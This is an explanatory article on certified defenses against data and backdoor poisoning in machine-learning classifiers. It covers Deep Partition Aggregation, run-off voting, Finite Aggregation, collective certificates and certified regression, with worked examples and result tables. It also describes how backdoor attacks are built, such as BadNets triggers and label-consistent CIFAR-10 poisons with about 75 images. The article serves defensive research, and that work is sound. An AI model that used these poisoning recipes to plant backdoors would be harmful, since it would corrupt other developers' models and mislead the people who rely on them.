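# Certified defenses against backdoor poisoning

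## What backdoor poisoning is and what a certificate promises

To build an image classifier, a developer collects pictures with their correct labels (the training set) and runs a training algorithm, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. The developer then applies the model to new pictures, called test inputs. Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change what the trained model does. Outsiders can often do this because developers fill training sets from crowdsourcing, user uploads and public repositories. A certified defense is a training method that comes with a mathematical proof that, for a particular test input, no poisoning attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

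*Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on particular test inputs. For example, a company might poison a recommendation engine so that it favors the company's own product. Both attacks alter only the training data. A backdoor attacker also alters the test input. The poisoned examples teach the model a behavior, the backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger.

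### A patch that forces a label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated backdoor poisoning on handwritten digits. They picked random training images, added copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, gave the copies a wrong label they chose, and retrained the network. Its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, it gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. In a test on street signs, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the network classed about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because the developer's held-out images do not contain the trigger.

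Gu and colleagues let their attacker control the whole training procedure, as a dishonest contractor might. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, studied an attacker who can only slip examples into a training set that someone else uses. They reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks "bird" as the target label, selects some photographs at random, stamps a 3×3 black-and-white pattern into the corner of each, and labels them all "bird". The model learns to associate the pattern with the label, so when the attacker later stamps the pattern on a picture of a truck, the model outputs "bird". About 75 poisoned photographs, 0.15% of the training set, made the attack very effective. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target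 label once they carry the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which poisoned examples can have visibly wrong labels, such as a truck labeled "bird", from clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a label that a person would accept. Wrong labels can help a defender find poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set that contained 100 poisoned images among 50,000. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

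Restricting the attack to correctly labeled images, without other changes, makes it mostly fail. A model can recognize a bird by its shape, so it relies little on the pattern in the corner. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues first distorted the images slightly, so that they still looked like birds to a person but were hard for a model to classify by content, which made the pattern the easier cue. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

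### Why defenders wanted proofs

This episode is typical of the field. A simple filter catches mislabeled images, and the next attack uses only correctly labeled ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that bypassed a broad range of filters for anomalous training data. Hammoudeh uses the term empirical defenses for such filters and other methods that rely on observed features of known attacks, and notes that attackers can often bypass them with very little effort. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, present certified defenses as a way out of this "cat-and-mouse game". *RPP* (2026) still criticizes empirical defenses on the same grounds. A developer can usefully run them alongside a certified defense, but a good score against known attacks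 does not limit what a new attack can do.

### The definition

Write $f(D, x)$ for the answer that a model gives to test input $x$ after training on the set $D$. Let $d(D, D')$ count the changes that turn $D$ into another training set $D'$, and let $r$ be the poison budget, the most changes the attacker may make. A certificate for $x$ at budget $r$ is a proof that

$$f(D', x) = f(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le r.$$

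*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) states the property in essentially this form. The formula contains no trigger or attack method. It covers every training set within the budget, including the one an attacker with full knowledge of $x$ and the training algorithm would choose.

The obvious way to check it is to train on every such $D'$ and compare the answers. In a toy example from Drews and colleagues, an attacker may have contributed up to two of the 13 training points, and trying every removal of zero, one or two points takes 92 training runs. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, it takes about $10^{23}$. Certified defenses are, in effect, different ways of avoiding this enumeration.

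The formula also assumes that training is a fixed function of the data, but ordinary neural network training depends on random choices and the order of the examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which combines the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data, removes this dependence by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds. Other methods, such as the one in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), keep the randomness and give a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

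### Radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest poison budget for which a method proves the prediction unchanged. Some works, such as *Run-Off Election* (2023), instead define a certificate as a provable lower bound on the number of samples the attacker needs to change the prediction, so a proof that the attacker needs at least ten corresponds to a radius of nine. Both numbers reflect only what the method can prove, so the prediction may withstand far more poisoning, and a radius of zero does not mean that an attack exists.

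Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers that budget. The median certified radius is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. Suppose a model classifies four photographs correctly, with certified radii of 12, 9, 3 and 0, and a fifth wrongly, with a radius of 20. Ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy, which excludes the misclassified photograph despite its large radius, is 60% at a budget of 3 and 40% at a budget of 9, so the median certified radius is 3.

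Levine and Feizi point out that these figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisons, up to the full budget, for each test input. A real attacker usually has to poison the data once. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) therefore also defines certified accuracy for a single set of poisons used against the whole test set, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. Most papers report the per-input figure, which is more pessimistic.

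### What a defender learns from possibly poisoned data

The definition does not require $D$ to be the clean training set. This makes certificates usable, because a defender rarely has the clean set. Suppose the defender has $D'$, which may contain poison, and computes a certified radius of $r$ for some input. If the attacker made at most $r$ changes, the clean set lies within distance $r$ of $D'$, so the certificate guarantees that training on the clean set would have given the same prediction for that input.

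The argument needs a distance that is the same in both directions. If the attacker can only add examples, the defender has to check removals. In an example from Drews and colleagues, a defender who suspects that an attacker contributed ten points checks whether the answer stays the same whichever ten points are deleted.

Given the truck with the pattern in its corner, a model trained on clean data would presumably answer "truck", while the poisoned model answers "bird". Any valid certificate for "bird" must then have a radius smaller than the number of changes the attacker made, because undoing those changes restores the clean training set and changes the answer. If the defended model answers "truck" with a large enough radius, the attack has failed on this picture. The proof compares two training sets on the same input, so it doesn't show whether the stamped truck gets the same answer as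 the unstamped one. The section "Proofs that also cover a trigger in the test input" covers that question.

The answer that clean data would have given may itself be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". It earns a certificate for every input at any poisoning budget, but it is useless. Such an algorithm qualifies under the definition of certification in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021). Balcan and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the answer is correct, but they have to assume that the true labeling rule belongs to a class of rules fixed in advance, which is hard to check for photographs.

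A certificate also applies to only one prediction. A model can contain a working backdoor and still have large certified radii on ordinary images, since the attacker never meant to change those predictions. High certified accuracy on clean test images therefore does not show that a model is free of backdoors. The defender cannot learn from the proof how many examples the attacker changed. The proof assumes that the defender ran the prescribed training procedure, so it does not protect against the dishonest contractor described by Gu and colleagues, who can set the network's parameters directly.

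### Units of the poison budget

A radius is hard to interpret without its unit. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, so editing one example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Jia and colleagues count the smallest number of examples to modify, delete or insert, so the same edit counts as one. Gao and colleagues distinguish attackers who replace examples, flip labels, add examples, remove examples, or both add and remove them. The table gives the size of two versions of the 75-image attack in the more common units.

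| Unit of the budget | 75 new poisoned images inserted | 75 existing images stamped and relabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions or deletions | 75 | 150 |
| Examples modified, inserted or deleted | 75 | 75 |
| Replaced examples (size of the set fixed) | not covered | 75 |
| Flipped labels (images trusted) | not covered | not covered |
| Size of change to images (labels trusted) | not covered | not covered |

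A radius of 100 would thus cover both attacks in the second row and only the inserted images in the first.

Budgets that limit the size of changes are even harder to compare. They suit clean-label attacks, where the attacker alters images slightly and leaves the labels alone. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* adds up the size of the change over all training images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a 3×3 color patch can move one image by at most $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$ in Euclidean distance, so 75 stamped images use up to about 390 of such a budget. If a proof instead measures a single Euclidean distance over the whole training set, treated as one long list of numbers, the same attack uses at most 45.

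In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) describe the attacker with four limits: how many training examples change, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. They look for every combination of limits that a prediction withstands, since its tolerance on one can depend on the others. Most papers still report a single number for one of these limits.

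### The datasets and the kinds of evidence

Most of the experiments use a few small image datasets. Their sizes matter because a budget of 100 poisoned examples is a much larger share of some than of others.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training examples | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grayscale | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| MNIST 1-versus-7 | the ones and sevens from MNIST | 2 | 13,007 | about 6,500 |
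| CIFAR-10 | color photographs of objects and animals | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | about 900 |

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much poisoning a model can withstand. Proofs based on vote counting or randomization work with nearly any model and give a poisoning budget with which an attacker provably cannot change the prediction. Exhaustive checks consider every training set an attacker could produce within the budget, but only for one learning algorithm, such as decision-tree learning. Some of these checks overestimate what the attacker can do and so miss predictions that are safe. Others, such as the method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), aim to settle every case. Attack experiments give an upper bound on what can be certified. If 75 poisoned images flip a prediction, no valid certificate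 for that model and input can reach 75. Theorems limit what any defense can achieve. Other evidence covers how much computation certificates require and whether anyone uses them.

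## Proof by counting votes: one model for each part of the data

Training on every possible poisoned dataset is impractical. In 2020, Levine and Feizi avoided this with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which splits the training data into many separate partitions, trains one model on each, and takes the most common answer. Inserting one poisoned example changes one partition, and so at most one model's answer. The vote counts therefore give a lower limit on how many examples an attacker must insert to change the winning answer.

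### How DPA trains and predicts

The developer first picks the number of partitions, $k$, which is also the number of base models.

1. Compute a hash of every training example. A hash is a fixed function that turns a piece of data into a number. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of the image, divide the sum by $k$, and use the remainder to pick the partition.
2. Train one base model on each partition, in such a way that the same examples always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the images in each partition by their pixel values and use the partition's number as the random seed.
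3. Run all $k$ base models on the test input and count their answers as votes. The label with the most votes wins. Labels have a fixed numbering, and in a tie the label with the smaller number wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that neither the other examples nor the size of the dataset affects which partition an example goes to.

### The certificate

Let $c$ be the winning label for test input $x$, with $n_c$ votes, and let $c'$ be any other label, with $n_{c'}$ votes. Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes $r$ training examples in total.

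Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one partition, so at most $r$ partitions change. A base model with an unchanged partition is the same model as before and gives the same answer, so at most $r$ votes change. In the worst case, every one of those votes moves from $c$ to $c'$. The winner then has $n_c - r$ votes and the rival has $n_{c'} + r$, so each change has cut the margin by two. The label $c$ still wins if

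$$n_c - r \ge n_{c'} + r + \mathbb{1}[c' < c],$$

where the last term is 1 if $c'$ has the smaller number and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for $r$ and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the developer uses 250 partitions, and for the stamped truck from the CIFAR-10 attack in the previous section, 140 base models answer "truck", 60 answer "bird", and the other 50 are spread over the remaining labels. "Bird" wins ties because it comes before "truck" in CIFAR-10's numbering. The radius is $(140 - 60 - 1)/2 = 39.5$, which rounds down to 39. After 39 insertions, the worst possible count is 101 to 99, and "truck" still wins. After 40, it is 100 to 100, and "bird" wins the tie. If "truck" had the smaller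 number, the radius would be 40.

The attacker could also switch some of the 50 scattered votes to the runner-up, but each switch narrows the margin by only one. *Run-Off Election*, which the next section covers, gets larger radii by using these votes.

An edited image counts as two changes, so a radius of 39 covers only 19 edited images. It does not cover the attack with 75 inserted images. If the hash scattered those images at random, they would land in about 65 of the 250 partitions, which is more than the 40 votes the attacker needs.

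### Where the proof needs determinism

The hash must assign each image to the same partition regardless of what else is in the dataset. Suppose the developer instead sorted all 50,000 images and assigned them to the 250 partitions in turn. An image inserted near the start of the order would push every later image into the next partition. Nearly all the partitions would change, so the claim that $r$ insertions affect at most $r$ partitions would fail even for $r = 1$. A hash that used new random numbers on each run would change the partitions even without an attacker.

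Training must also be deterministic, or a base model's vote could change even when its partition doesn't. In the worked example, 39 insertions can leave "truck" ahead by 101 to 99. If one of the 211 base models with clean partitions answers "bird" instead of "truck" because its training run went slightly differently, the vote ties and "bird" wins the tie.

Training a neural network twice on the same data often produces different models. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing one weight by a single bit before training produced a substantially different model. Computers also round sums slightly differently depending on the order of the additions, and that order can vary between runs. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 training runs of one small network on one machine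 produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

Levine and Feizi wrote their code in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, and made training deterministic by fixing the random seed. But according to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018, updated May 2026), identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across versions of the library or across hardware. On a fixed platform, the developer can also switch off algorithms whose results vary from run to run, though this often slows training. Strictly speaking, then, a DPA certificate applies only to retraining with the same software on the same kind of machine.

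The quality of the hash matters much less. If the hash is a plain sum of pixel values, an attacker can send an image to almost any partition by brightening a few pixels. This does not weaken the certificate, because the proof already covers the worst case, in which every poisoned example lands in a different partition and each one can change a vote. Poisoned examples that share a partition can change only one vote in total.

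Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the pixel sum has still led some researchers to wrongly assume that attackers can easily target a chosen base model. Wang and Feizi replaced the pixel sum with a weighted sum whose weights the defender draws at random, which makes the partition hard to manipulate.

### What DPA certified, and the trade between votes and data

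Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image datasets. The radius in the table is the median certified radius.

| Dataset | Partitions ($k$) | Training images per partition | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius (insertions or deletions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
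| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The main results are certificates against 509 poisoned examples on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.85% and 0.018% of the training sets. Levine and Feizi described them as the first certificates of this kind against general poisoning, where the attacker can insert or delete any examples.

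The vote is much more accurate than the individual base models because they make different mistakes. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, a single base model is wrong about half the time, but the wrong votes are split among nine digits, while the correct votes all go to one. Voting helps less if the base models make the same mistakes. When Levine and Feizi gave all base models the same random seed, the accuracy of the vote dropped slightly in all seven DPA experiments, so they used a different seed for each model.

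The number of partitions, $k$, affects the radius in two ways. The margin is at most $k$ votes, so no radius can exceed $k/2$, and certifying 100 insertions takes at least 200 partitions. But with more partitions, each base model trains on fewer images and is less accurate, so the models disagree more and the margin shrinks. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raised the median radius by 61 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the median radius. With 1,000 partitions, each has about five images per class, and the vote is right less than half the time, so there is no median radius.

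The median hides part of the picture. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* includes a rerun of DPA on CIFAR-10 with certified accuracy at several budgets:

| Budget (insertions or deletions) | 50 partitions | 250 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.6% |

So 250 partitions work better against larger attacks, even though they give a smaller median radius. But the classifier then gets only 56% of clean images right, which is poor for CIFAR-10.

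A base model that needs less data allows more partitions at the same base accuracy. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) kept the same network but trained it with a stronger set of random image distortions, a smaller learning rate and many more passes over the data. The new base models matched the old ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and with a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB. The extra partitions this allowed roughly doubled the certified budget on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues also conjecture that DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

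On harder tasks, accuracy can fall sharply with even a few partitions. Wang and Feizi ran DPA on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. With only three partitions, and somewhat narrower networks to save computation, the vote was right 35.9% of the time.

The same limit applies when few examples are labeled. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extended DPA's theorem to graphs, which consist of items and the links between them. They observe that the proof holds even when examples depend on one another, as long as each item an attacker might change is assigned to a partition without regard to the other such items. Extending the theorem was easy, but the resulting accuracy was low. On Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes of papers, 281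 partitions left an average of four labeled papers in each, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 partitions, the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one model trained on everything. To improve accuracy, Gosch, Chen and colleagues let each base model label more papers for itself and train on those labels too.

### When only the labels are in doubt

The shortage of data per vote is much less severe if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, as can happen when a company takes its own photographs but pays strangers to label them. For this case Levine and Feizi propose Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), which differs from DPA in two ways.

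First, SS-DPA partitions the data without using the labels. It sorts the images by pixel values and deals them out in turn. This scheme would fail for DPA, but it is safe here because the attacker cannot insert, delete or alter any image. The partitions are almost exactly equal in size, which increases the radius slightly. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the median radius was 645 flipped labels, compared with 606 when a hash assigned the images. A flipped label leaves its image in the same partition, so one flip changes at most one vote. The radius formula is unchanged, but the radius now counts flipped labels.

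Second, every base model can learn from all the images, with only the labels split among the models. Levine and Feizi first train one network on all the images without labels. On MNIST, it learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it learns to match two distorted copies of the same image. The network turns each image into useful features, and each base model then needs only a few labels to learn which features go with which class. The developer trains the shared network once, so the computation for this step does not grow with $k$.

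| Dataset | Partitions ($k$) | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius (flipped labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 |
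| GTSRB | 200 | 91.5% | 96.3% | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 1,000 lowers accuracy by less than two points and raises the median radius from 25 to 392. At 50 partitions the median radius is $k/2$, the maximum possible, so the base models are unanimous or nearly so on at least half of the test images. The best earlier certificate against label flips, which relied on random label noise, had a median radius of 175 on CIFAR-10 and less than 200 on MNIST.

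The most extreme result comes from telling ones from sevens in MNIST. Levine and Feizi gave each of the 13,007 training images its own partition, so each base model sees a single label. They first grouped the images into two clusters by similarity, without using the labels. Each base model gives a test image the same label as its one training image if both fall into the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images. Each of these had a certified radius of 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training labels, which implies a vote of 12,456 to 551. Such large radii are possible when the images separate almost perfectly into classes without labels, which is rarely true outside such simple tasks.

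SS-DPA gives no guarantee against an attacker who stamps a trigger on training images. The shared network learns from every image, so one altered image could in principle affect all the base models, and the vote margin can no longer certify the prediction. The usual backdoor attack changes both images and labels, so the developer has to use plain DPA, which has much smaller certified radii.

### What the proof assumes about each vote

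DPA's certificate has no failure probability. Methods that estimate votes from random samples have a small chance of error on each test input, and these chances add up over many inputs. DPA avoids this with little loss of robustness. Levine and Feizi compared their fixed partitions with an idealized scheme that gives each of infinitely many base models a random set of 50 labels out of 60,000. If an attacker flips 200 labels, at most 16.7% of the base models in the fixed scheme see a flipped label, against 15.4% in the random one. A real random scheme would lose some of that advantage, because the developer can train only a limited number of models and has to allow for sampling error.

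The certificate also holds for any deterministic learning algorithm, because the proof uses only the fact that a base model gives the same answer when its training data is unchanged.

To be this general, the proof has to assume that changing a single example in a base model's data gives the attacker full control over that model's vote. In a partition of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one bad image usually doesn't have that much influence. Wang and Feizi tested this on their small-image version of ImageNet, with 16 partitions and hence a certified radius of at most eight. They put a black square on 32 training images and changed their labels to the target class. When they put the same square on test images, a single model gave the target label 70% of the time, but the vote did so only 23% of the time. With 128 poisoned images, the vote gave the target label 84% of the time, so the protection beyond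 the certified radius shrank quickly, and it was never guaranteed.

The assumption that one flipped label can change a base model's vote is more pessimistic when the partitions are large. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label flips each base model withstands. With few, large partitions, their certificates were far larger than those from vote counting alone. The gap closed as they increased the number of partitions, because a base model with only a few dozen labels really can change its answer after one flip.

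## Tighter vote counting

DPA's certificate uses only the vote totals for a test input and assumes the worst case for everything else. For the stamped truck in the previous section, 140 of the 250 base models voted for "truck", 60 for "bird" and 50 for other labels, which gave a certified radius of 39 insertions or deletions. Later methods keep the voting but use more of what the defender knows, which gives larger certified radii.

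### A second vote between the top two labels

A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the highest-scoring one. A base model that outputs "ship" for the truck also has scores for "truck" and "bird", which DPA doesn't use. *Run-Off Election* uses these scores in a second round of voting. The base models first vote as in DPA. Then each votes again, for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher, and the winner is the final answer.

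Suppose 30 of the 50 scattered models score "truck" above "bird" and the other 20 score "bird" higher. "Truck" then wins the second round 170 to 80. A poisoned example still changes only one base model, so the attacker needs 45 examples, up from 40 against DPA, to force a tie at 125, which "bird" wins.

The second round also gives the attacker new ways to win, which the certificate must rule out. Suppose "automobile" came third in the first round, with 20 votes.

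- The attacker could push "truck" out of the top two. "Bird" and "automobile" must then both overtake it. Moving one vote from "truck" to "bird" closes that gap by two votes and the gap to "automobile" by one. The gaps are 80 and 120, or 200 votes in total, and each example closes at most three, so this takes at least 67 examples.
- The attacker could lift "automobile" past "bird" in the first round and have it beat "truck" in the second. The first step takes 20 examples. If the base models prefer "truck" to "automobile" by 185 to 65, the second step takes 60. The same examples might do both jobs, so the certificate counts 60 and not 80.

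If no other label offers a cheaper route, the attacker needs 45 examples, and the certified radius is 44.

The second round helps only if most of the leftover base models vote for the winner. If the 50 had split evenly, the radius would have stayed at 39, and if 35 of them had voted for "bird", it would have dropped to 29. In the experiments, most of the leftover models usually voted for the winner. Accuracy on clean data fell slightly because the final answer now depends on every base model, including those that classify the image poorly.

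### Overlapping training sets

Finite Aggregation, the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, changes how the defender builds the training sets. It has two settings: $k$, which plays the same role as in DPA, and $d$, the number of base models trained on each example.

1. Hash the training data into $kd$ small parts.
2. Send each small part to $d$ of the $kd$ training sets, by a fixed rule that gives every training set $d$ parts.
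3. Train one base model on each training set and take the most common answer.

Each base model still learns from about $1/k$ of the data, so it is about as accurate as a DPA base model. A poisoned example now reaches $d$ base models, but these still cast one in $k$ of the votes. The certificate is tighter because it accounts for which base models share a part. DPA has to assume that each poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the rival. But the $d$ models that share a part often disagree about the test input, and poisoning a model that already votes for the rival does not narrow the winner's lead.

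For each small part $j$, let $a_j$ be the number of its $d$ models that answer with the winning label $c$, and $b_j$ the number that answer with neither $c$ nor the rival $c'$. A poisoned example in that part can narrow the margin by at most

$$w_j = 2a_j + b_j \le 2d.$$

The certificate holds at budget $r$ if, for every rival $c'$, the $r$ largest values of $w_j$ sum to at most $n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$. If every $w_j$ were $2d$, this would be DPA's condition.

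With $d = 16$ there would be 4,000 base models for the truck. If they voted in the same proportions as before, the margin after the tie rule would be 1,279 votes. Assuming each example can shift the margin by the full 32 votes gives the old radius of 39. But $w_j$ averages about 21, and if every part had that value, the radius would be 60. The attacker will pick the parts with the most "truck" voters, so the true radius is somewhere in between.

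On CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$ and $d = 16$, about half of the test images got a larger radius than DPA's formula gave for the same 4,000 models, by 3.2 on average. Accuracy on clean data was 55.9%, compared with 55.8% for DPA.

Without this tighter vote counting, overlap between training sets doesn't help. Chen and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed and used several hash functions to add more sets. The guarantee improved until the sets together covered the data once, as in DPA, and then declined slightly because each poisoned example could affect more base models.

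### What the extra votes are worth

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$ at four budgets, counted in insertions or deletions. In "averaged DPA", the defender trains 16 networks on each partition with different random seeds and averages their scores, so each partition still has one vote.

| Method | Networks trained | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 13.6% |
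| DPA with run-off | 250 | 46.1% | 37.9% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% | 20.5% |
| Averaged DPA | 4,000 | 45.5% | 36.4% | 21.9% | 16.6% |
| Averaged DPA with run-off | 4,000 | 46.9% | 39.5% | 25.5% | 19.8% |

The run-off needs no extra training, and it roughly matches or beats Finite Aggregation at every budget in the table except the smallest. Training the 250 networks took about three hours on one graphics card, compared with about 47 hours for the 4,000 that Finite Aggregation uses. The two methods work well together, but even combined they add only four to seven points to DPA.

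The largest gain in *Run-Off Election* is 27 points over Finite Aggregation, on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and a budget of 20, but the run-off accounts for very little of it. Finite Aggregation certified 19.9% of test images, while averaged DPA with 32 networks per partition certified 47.0% without the run-off and 47.6% with it. Doubling the networks per partition from 16 to 32 raised the result without the run-off from 26.0% to 47.0%, but the same doubling on GTSRB added less than one point. Averaging alone seems unlikely to explain the jump on CIFAR-10.

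### One attack against many predictions

Ordinary certified accuracy lets the attacker poison the data afresh for each test image, so it underestimates robustness when different images are vulnerable through different base models. Suppose there are four base models and two images, and ties go to the correct label. On the first image, models 1 and 2 are correct and the other two give two different wrong answers. On the second, models 3 and 4 are correct. One poisoned example can overturn either prediction, so neither is certified at a budget of one. But no single example can overturn both, so at least one is certain to survive.

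Chen and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem. Each base model gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker controls it and 0 if not. For disjoint partitions, at most $r$ of the variables can be 1, where $r$ counts insertions and deletions. The attacker chooses every controlled model's answer on every test input. A solver looks for the choice that overturns the most predictions, and the number left unchanged is the collective certificate. This certificate is never weaker than certifying each image separately, and the solver can skip any image whose own radius is at least $r$.

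The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the damage. The total can overstate the damage but never understate it, because the attacker is allowed a different attack on each group. With one image per group, the method gives the ordinary count.

With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 10, counting votes separately for each image certified 47.1% accuracy. The collective certificate reached 51.1% when the solver ran on groups of images, and 48.5% when it ran on the whole test set with a time limit of about two seconds per image. On the two-class Electricity dataset, with 20 base models, the solver found the exact answer within 100 seconds. The number of predictions an attacker could overturn was 40% smaller than the input-by-input count for one insertion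 or deletion, and 24% smaller for a budget of five. The gap narrows because a larger budget makes it easier to find one attack that affects many inputs.

A collective certificate gives the number of predictions that survive but not which ones. This is useful to a developer concerned with overall accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular image, and backdoors usually target particular images. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies collective certification to an attacker who has to keep a language model misbehaving over several turns of a conversation.

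### Predicting numbers

Voting needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that predicts a number, such as a house price. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) instead has each base model predict a number and uses the median, or middle value, as the final answer. One corrupted base model can move an average by any amount, but it can move the median at most to a neighboring value.

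The guarantee also has to change, since a predicted price will nearly always move a little. The defender chooses a limit $\xi$, and the certificate proves that the prediction stays at or below it. Each base model then in effect votes on whether the answer is at most $\xi$. If $T$ is the number of base models, an odd number, and $L$ of them predict at most $\xi$, the radius is

$$R = L - \frac{T+1}{2}.$$

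Suppose five base models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the limit is 5.4. Four predictions are within the limit, so the radius is $4 - 3 = 1$. If the attacker replaces the 2 with a huge number, the median moves from 4 to 5. A second replacement moves it to 6, over the limit. To keep a prediction between two limits, the defender computes a radius for each and takes the smaller.

So far this is DPA with two labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd also drop DPA's worst-case assumption about each vote, which they call the unit-cost assumption. Suppose the four models that predict 2, 3, 4 and 5 take 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes to corrupt. The attacker has to corrupt two of them to move the median past 5.4, which takes at least seven changes, so the radius rises from 1 to 6.

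Finding how many training-set changes would corrupt each base model is hard. Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain each base model once for every example in its training set, leaving that example out. If the prediction stays within the limit every time, corrupting that model takes at least two deletions. Proving that it takes at least three would require retraining with each pair left out in turn. This method covers only deletions, which suits a defender who suspects that outsiders added examples.

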